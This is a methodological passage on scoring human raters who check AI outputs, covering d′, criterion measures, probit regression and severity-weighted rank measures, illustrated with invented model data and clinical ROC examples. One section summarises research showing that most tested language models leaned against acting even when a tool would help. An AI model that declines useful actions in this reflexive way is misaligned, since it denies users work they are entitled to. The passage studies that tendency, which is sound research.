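| Major or worse | d′ 1.42, c +0.18 | d′ 1.81, c +0.38 |
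| Critical only | d′ 1.87, c −0.35 | d′ 2.08, c −0.24 |

Raters seem better at judging Model A's outputs under the any-error rule and better at judging Model B's under the other two. The whole difference comes from 24 Model B outputs with minor errors, which raters approved but would have rejected if they had rejected minor errors as often as they did for Model A. If minor errors count, those approvals are misses, and H falls from 0.50 to 0.40. If minor errors don't count, the approvals are correct, and F falls from 0.186 to 0.10 under the "major or worse" rule.

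Both results are right. Raters are worse at telling Model B's flawless outputs from its flawed ones, which matters to someone who wants no false statements. They are better at telling its seriously wrong outputs from the rest, which matters to someone who accepts small errors and doesn't want raters to reject usable work. The same reversal will occur whenever two models have the same mix of outputs and differ in rejection rate at only one intermediate severity level. The extra rejections count as hits if the threshold is below that level and as false alarms if it is above.

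A researcher could easily miss the difference in a study of this size. If all the decisions were independent, the 95 per cent interval for Model B's d′ minus Model A's would run from −0.69 to +0.18 under the any-error rule and from −0.04 to +0.81 under "major or worse". Both intervals include zero, so someone who looked only at d′ might report that the models were equally easy to check. But the rejection rates for minor errors differ by 20 percentage points, with an interval from 10 to 30.

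### Sensitivity at each severity level

To find the cause of a reversal, researchers can calculate a separate d′ for each severity level. H is the rejection rate at that level, and F is always the rejection rate for clean outputs.

| Severity level compared with clean outputs | Model A's d′ | Model B's d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.76 | 0 |
| Major | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Critical | 2.56 | 2.56 |

The table shows that the models differ only in their minor errors. Raters treat Model B's minor errors the same as no error, because they either overlook or tolerate them, and only follow-up questions can show which.

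A measure of bias should stay the same when the rule changes. For Model A, c falls from +0.64 to −0.35 as the threshold rises, because it measures the criterion from a neutral point that moves. −z(F), with F taken only from clean outputs, measures the criterion from the centre of the clean curve. It is 1.28 for both models under every rule, so raters reject an output only when it seems at least 1.28 standard deviations worse than a typical clean one. Unlike c, it doesn't show whether raters lean towards approval or rejection overall.

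This analysis assumes that the models' clean outputs seem equally clean to raters. If Model B wrote so awkwardly that its true statements sounded doubtful, raters with the same criterion would reject more of its clean outputs, and −z(F) would fall even though the raters were no stricter. Adding the same set of clean reference outputs to both halves of the study would help detect this. Like any analysis that uses d′, this one also assumes that the bell curves are equally wide.

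All of a model's d′ values depend on the same F. If raters had rejected 24 of Model A's clean outputs instead of 16, each of its three d′ values would have been about 0.25 lower. The 0.78 gap between its d′ values for minor and major errors would have stayed the same, because subtracting one d′ from another cancels out F.

Separate values also keep a model from looking easier to check just because its errors are more severe. Suppose Model C has the same rejection rates as Model A at every level, but its 240 flawed outputs consist of 40 minor, 80 major and 120 critical ones. Under the any-error rule, Model C has an H of 0.70 and a d′ of 1.81, compared with a d′ of 1.28 for Model A. Raters are no better at catching errors of any given severity from Model C. Its d′ is higher because it makes three times as many critical errors, which are easy to catch.

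### Planted errors of different sizes

*EduPanel* has real results broken down in this way. The AI system scored teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The researchers altered some of its scores by two points or more and asked 12 experts how far they agreed with each score, also from 1 to 5. An agreement of 1 or 2 counted as catching an error. With the experts' false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, this gives the following values of d′:

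| Size of planted error | Caught | d′ | d′ per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| 3 points | 41% | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| 4 points | 55% | 1.41 | 0.35 |

Sensitivity rose almost exactly in proportion to the size of the error, by about 0.35 per point. At that rate, the experts would catch an error half the time only if it were roughly 3.6 points, nearly the full width of the scale. The overall catch rate of 44 per cent therefore depends on how many errors of each size the researchers planted, and would have been 29 per cent if they had planted only two-point errors.

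The study also reports an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.77, meaning that a planted error received less agreement than a correct score 77 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. The AUC uses all five levels of agreement, so it doesn't depend on treating 2 as the cut-off for a catch. It stayed between 0.77 and 0.78 when the researchers worked out the true scores in five different ways. That is reassuring about the labels for the correct scores, but less so about the errors, which the researchers planted themselves.

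The experts' task was easier than ordinary checking in several ways. None of the planted errors was as small as one point, and scores one point from the truth counted as correct. The researchers excluded six unaltered scores that were further off, as well as planted errors that the experts could not have recognised from the video alone. There were only 26 planted errors in 12 videos, so the steady rise in d′ might partly reflect which videos happened to contain the largest errors.

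### Fitting one line to all the levels

A probit regression summarises the rejection rates at every severity level with two numbers. It fits the equation

z(probability of rejection) = b × severity − k

to the decisions, with severity coded as 0 for clean, 1 for minor, 2 for major and 3 for critical. The slope, b, shows how much worse an output seems, in standard deviations, with each step in severity, so it measures sensitivity. The constant k is the regression's estimate of −z(F), the criterion measured from clean outputs. The line crosses zero at a severity of k/b, where raters reject half of the outputs. A late crossing point indicates a lean towards approval.

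| | Slope (b) | Criterion (k) | Crossing point (k/b) | Predicted rejection rates, clean to critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.81 | 1.32 | 1.62 | 9%, 31%, 62%, 87% |
| Model B | 0.86 | 1.60 | 1.86 | 5%, 23%, 55%, 84% |

The line fits Model A well, with every predicted rate within three percentage points of the real one. Raters start to reject most outputs at the crossing point, which is somewhere between minor and major severity.

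For Model B, the regression is misleading. It makes raters seem slightly more sensitive and distinctly more lenient than they were with Model A, although they rejected the same share of clean outputs from both. Raters treated Model B's clean and minor outputs alike but were much stricter with major errors. A straight line can't fit that abrupt change, so the regression predicts 28 rejections of minor outputs when there were 12. A standard test of fit gives a statistic of about 20 for Model B and 0.6 for Model A, and a value above 6 suggests that the line is wrong.

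The straight line assumes that each step in severity makes an output seem worse by the same amount, so researchers should plot the actual rejection rates beside the fitted line. They can also enter severity as four separate categories instead of numbers, which reproduces the d′ for each level exactly. The straight line works better when there are many levels with few outputs in each, or when the regression must also account for length, subject and differences between raters.

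Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* to study when language models choose to act. They wanted to compare criteria across tests, which is impossible with ordinary yes-or-no labels because the criterion then depends on each test's mix of examples. In their test, FlipAct, a model says whether using a tool would be wise in a given situation, such as running a humidifier in a very dry room. A fixed rule scores each question from −3 to +3 according to how much closer the tool would bring conditions to normal. The humidifier scores +2 in the very dry room and −2 in a dangerously wet one.

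For each of 44 models, they fitted a logistic curve, which has nearly the same shape as a probit curve, relating the share of "yes" answers to this score. The slope measured the model's sensitivity, and the score at which the model answered "yes" half the time measured its criterion. Most of the models with a reliable criterion were biased against answering "yes".

Like Model B, many of these models answered in a step pattern. In 19 of the 21 models with the most reliable criteria, the share of "yes" answers jumped significantly between scores of −1 and 0 and was flat on either side. The models responded to whether a tool would make things worse, but hardly at all to how much it would help. A step function predicted their answers to new questions as well as the curve did.

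Dong and colleagues also found two problems with the crossing point. First, it closely followed c divided by d′, so it measures bias relative to sensitivity rather than bias alone. If two groups of raters have the same k but one has twice the slope, that group's crossing point is half as high. Second, in 9 of the 21 models the share of "yes" answers never reached a half, so the crossing point had to be extrapolated beyond the data. Dong and colleagues therefore used only the sign and rank order of the crossing points. A study whose raters rejected fewer than half of even the critical outputs would also have to extrapolate, and would do better to report k.

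Some apparent bias may be a preference for one of the answers. Dong and colleagues tested 16 models with reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake. Four models mainly preferred the word "no", while the other 12 were reluctant to act whatever the wording. Researchers can check raters the same way, by asking half of them "Is this output acceptable?" and the other half "Should this output be rejected?"

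Models' sensitivity on FlipAct agreed with their sensitivity on three of four other tests, but their criterion on FlipAct did not consistently predict their criterion on the others. For a test of when models call a tool, the correlation between the two criteria was −0.01. Human raters may be more consistent than these language models. Still, if raters are lenient with biographies in one study, that is little reason to assume they will be lenient with code.

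### Rank measures for graded errors

Both d′ and probit regression rely on bell curves, whereas rank measures use only the order in which raters place the outputs. The most familiar rank measure, the AUC, needs every output to be either correct or incorrect, so it also changes with the threshold for counting an output as correct. *Evaluating the diagnostic powers of variables and their linear combinations* (Wang and Chang, 2011) gives the example of diabetes, which doctors diagnose from a continuous blood measurement with an agreed cut-off. If health authorities revise the cut-off, researchers may have to re-evaluate every test they had judged against the old one.

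Their solution is to calculate the AUC at each possible cut-off and take a weighted average. The researcher chooses the weights and can ignore extreme cut-offs that nobody would use. In *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*, Gneiting and Walz (2019) also average the AUCs, but they derive the weights from the data. They call the result the coefficient of predictive ability, or CPA. Each cut-off's weight is proportional to the number of outputs above it multiplied by the number below it. In the invented data, those products are 240 × 160 for "any error", 120 × 280 for "major or worse" and 40 × 360 for "critical only".

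The invented raters gave only yes-or-no decisions, so many pairs of outputs are tied. If each tie counts as half, the AUC is ½(1 + H − F).

| Threshold | Weight | Model A's AUC | Model B's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 44% | 0.700 | 0.650 |
| Major or worse | 39% | 0.757 | 0.800 |
| Critical only | 17% | 0.811 | 0.844 |
| Weighted average (CPA) | | 0.741 | 0.741 |

The models tie exactly by coincidence, but the tie shows how a single summary can hide a reversal. It also depends on the mix of outputs. With 80 clean outputs instead of 160, Model B would lead by about 0.02. Gneiting and Walz recommend showing the ROC curves for each threshold in sequence, as a "ROC movie". For four severity levels, a table of three AUCs serves the same purpose.

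CPA can also be read as the chance that raters rank two outputs of different severity correctly, with more weight on pairs that are further apart. Confusing a clean output with a critical one counts three times as much as confusing it with a minor one. The C index, which is common in medical research, weights all such pairs equally and is 0.697 for Model A and 0.689 for Model B. An equal-weight average of the three AUCs puts Model B ahead, by 0.765 to 0.756. The differences are tiny, but these three reasonable rank measures still lead to three different conclusions about how the models compare.

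The biostatistician Nancy Obuchowski developed a measure that lets researchers set a penalty for confusing each pair of severity levels. For each pair, the chance of ranking outputs from the two levels in the wrong order is multiplied by the penalty. The results are averaged, weighted by the number of pairs of outputs, and the average is subtracted from 1. *Factors That Could Impact on Liver Fibrosis Staging by Transient Elastography* (Perazzo, Veloso and colleagues, 2015) describes the measure's use for liver scarring, which doctors grade in five stages from F0 to F4. In one study of a liver stiffness test, the AUC was 0.61 for telling F1 from F2 and 0.85 for telling F4 from all lower stages.

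Adding healthy volunteers to that study raised the ordinary AUC for stage F2 or worse from 0.76 to 0.83, because they were easy to tell from the patients. The Obuchowski measure rose only from 0.883 to 0.894, and Perazzo and colleagues conclude that this kind of change in the sample does not affect it. Part of its stability may come from the scale, though. The penalty was 0.25 for each stage of difference, so most mistakes received penalties well below 1 and the scores were concentrated near the top of the scale.

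The penalties make the scores easy to misread. *nonbinROC*, a paper on software for calculating this family of measures, says the results can be interpreted as in ordinary ROC analysis, although they don't belong to any ROC curve. *Obesity Modifies the Performance of Fibrosis Biomarkers in Nonalcoholic Fatty Liver Disease* describes the measure as the probability of correctly ranking two patients at different stages. This description is exact only if every penalty is 1, in which case the measure equals the C index.

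With smaller penalties, even guessing earns a high score. If the penalties for the invented data are one third, two thirds and 1, a rater who rejects outputs at random scores 0.74 on average, and Models A and B both score 0.87. *Diagnostic accuracy and clinical utility of a new noninvasive index*, a study of fat in the liver, used penalties of 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for the same number of levels. With those penalties, the random rater scores 0.68 on average and both models score about 0.82. Anyone who reports the measure should state the penalties and the score for guessing.

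Rank measures also don't detect bias, since a strict rater and a lenient one can put the outputs in the same order. And they work well only with graded ratings. For example, a rater who could tell all four levels apart but had to answer yes or no, and rejected only the major and critical outputs, would get a CPA of 0.87 instead of 1.

### Choosing a rule for the purpose

| Purpose | Main result to report | What it assumes |
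|---|---|---|
| Screening out any falsehood | H, F, d′ and c under the any-error rule | The error record is complete |
| Deciding whether outputs are fit for use | The same four figures, with the threshold where experts would refuse an output | Raters and experts apply the same standard |
| Locating errors | Share of errors marked, false marks per output and right-reason hits | Someone can match each mark to a recorded error |
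| Limiting harm | Rejection rate for critical outputs, and the total harm from misses and false alarms | There are enough critical outputs, and someone can estimate the harm |
| Comparing models | d′ for each severity level against clean outputs, with −z(F) | Severity means the same for both models, and their clean outputs seem equally clean |

If raters are screening outputs for errors, Model A is the better choice, because they reject half of its flawed outputs but only 40 per cent of Model B's, with the same false-alarm rate. If they are deciding whether to use an output and minor errors are acceptable, Model B is better, because they catch as many of its serious errors as of Model A's and reject 24 fewer usable outputs.

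If the aim is to limit harm, which model is better depends on how much harm a rejection does. Suppose that approving a minor error does 1 unit of harm and that rejecting an output does 3 units, because someone has to rewrite it. The 24 additional approvals for Model B then do 24 units of harm but avoid 72 units from rewriting. If rewriting did less than 1 unit of harm, Model A would be better. Without marks on Model B's outputs, we can't tell which model's errors raters locate more reliably.

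Researchers usually compare models for some further purpose, so they should report the d′ for each level together with the result for that purpose. They should choose the purpose before writing the raters' instructions, so that the instructions match the main scoring rule.

### What to report

A reader needs at least the following to judge such a study:

1. The question put to raters, in its exact words, with the possible responses and which of them counted as a rejection.
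2. The main scoring rule, the definitions of the severity levels and any exclusions, with a statement that the researchers fixed them before seeing the ratings.
3. The number of outputs and the number of rejections at each severity level, separately for each model.
4. H, F, d′ and c under the main rule and at least one alternative.
5. Intervals that allow for variation among both outputs and raters.
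6. Any signs that the conclusion depends on the rule.

As with Nahar and colleagues' likes and dislikes, the result can depend heavily on what counts as a rejection. The experts in *EduPanel* could revise their own scores after seeing the AI's. They did so in 21 per cent of cases when the AI's score was a planted error and in 17 per cent when it was correct. If revisions had been counted as rejections instead of low agreement, d′ would have been 0.15 rather than 1.13. The lower figure would have been misleading, because an expert whose own score was already right had no reason to change it, but a reader given only that figure could not have known this.

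The counts by severity level are the most useful item to report and take up the least space. Four levels need eight numbers per model, and from these anyone can calculate the results under every threshold rule, the d′ for each level and the severity-weighted results. A study that scores claims should also report the number of claims, wrong claims and marks at each level.

The most informative alternative rule is usually the next threshold up or down, because it shows how the results change when the most doubtful group of outputs is reclassified. A study that uses "major or worse" should also report results for "any error". Excluding the minor outputs would not work as the alternative here, because it gives both models a d′ of 1.81 and hides the only difference between them.

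Researchers should report an interval for the difference between the models, since readers cannot reliably work it out from a separate interval for each model. To get this interval, they can resample outputs and raters as they would for claims, and record the difference in d′ each time. If both models answered the same questions, researchers should resample the two answers to each question as a pair.

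Radiologists call an analysis that allows for variation among both readers and cases "multi-reader, multi-case". *Bone Suppression Increases the Visibility of Invasive Pulmonary Aspergillosis in Chest Radiographs* used one to compare how well readers detected a lung infection in different versions of X-rays. *Evaluation of VGC Analyzer by Comparison with Gold Standard ROC Software* notes that an older program for single readers forced researchers to pool everyone's data, which hides the differences between readers. *EduPanel* gives an interval of 0.74 to 0.80 for its AUC, but the researchers resampled only the videos. The interval describes how these 12 experts might do with other videos, and would probably be wider if it also covered other experts. Resampling raters is unreliable when there are only two or three, so it is better to show each rater's results separately.

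A conclusion clearly depends on the scoring rule if the models' ranking reverses when the threshold moves, as it does for Models A and B. It may also depend on the rule if the interval for the difference excludes zero under one threshold but not another, or if c changes sign. A difference in the models' mix of error severity, as with Model C, is another warning sign. In any of these cases, the abstract should state the rule with the result. For example, it could say that raters caught fewer of Model B's minor errors but equally many of its major and critical ones, rather than that its errors were harder to detect.
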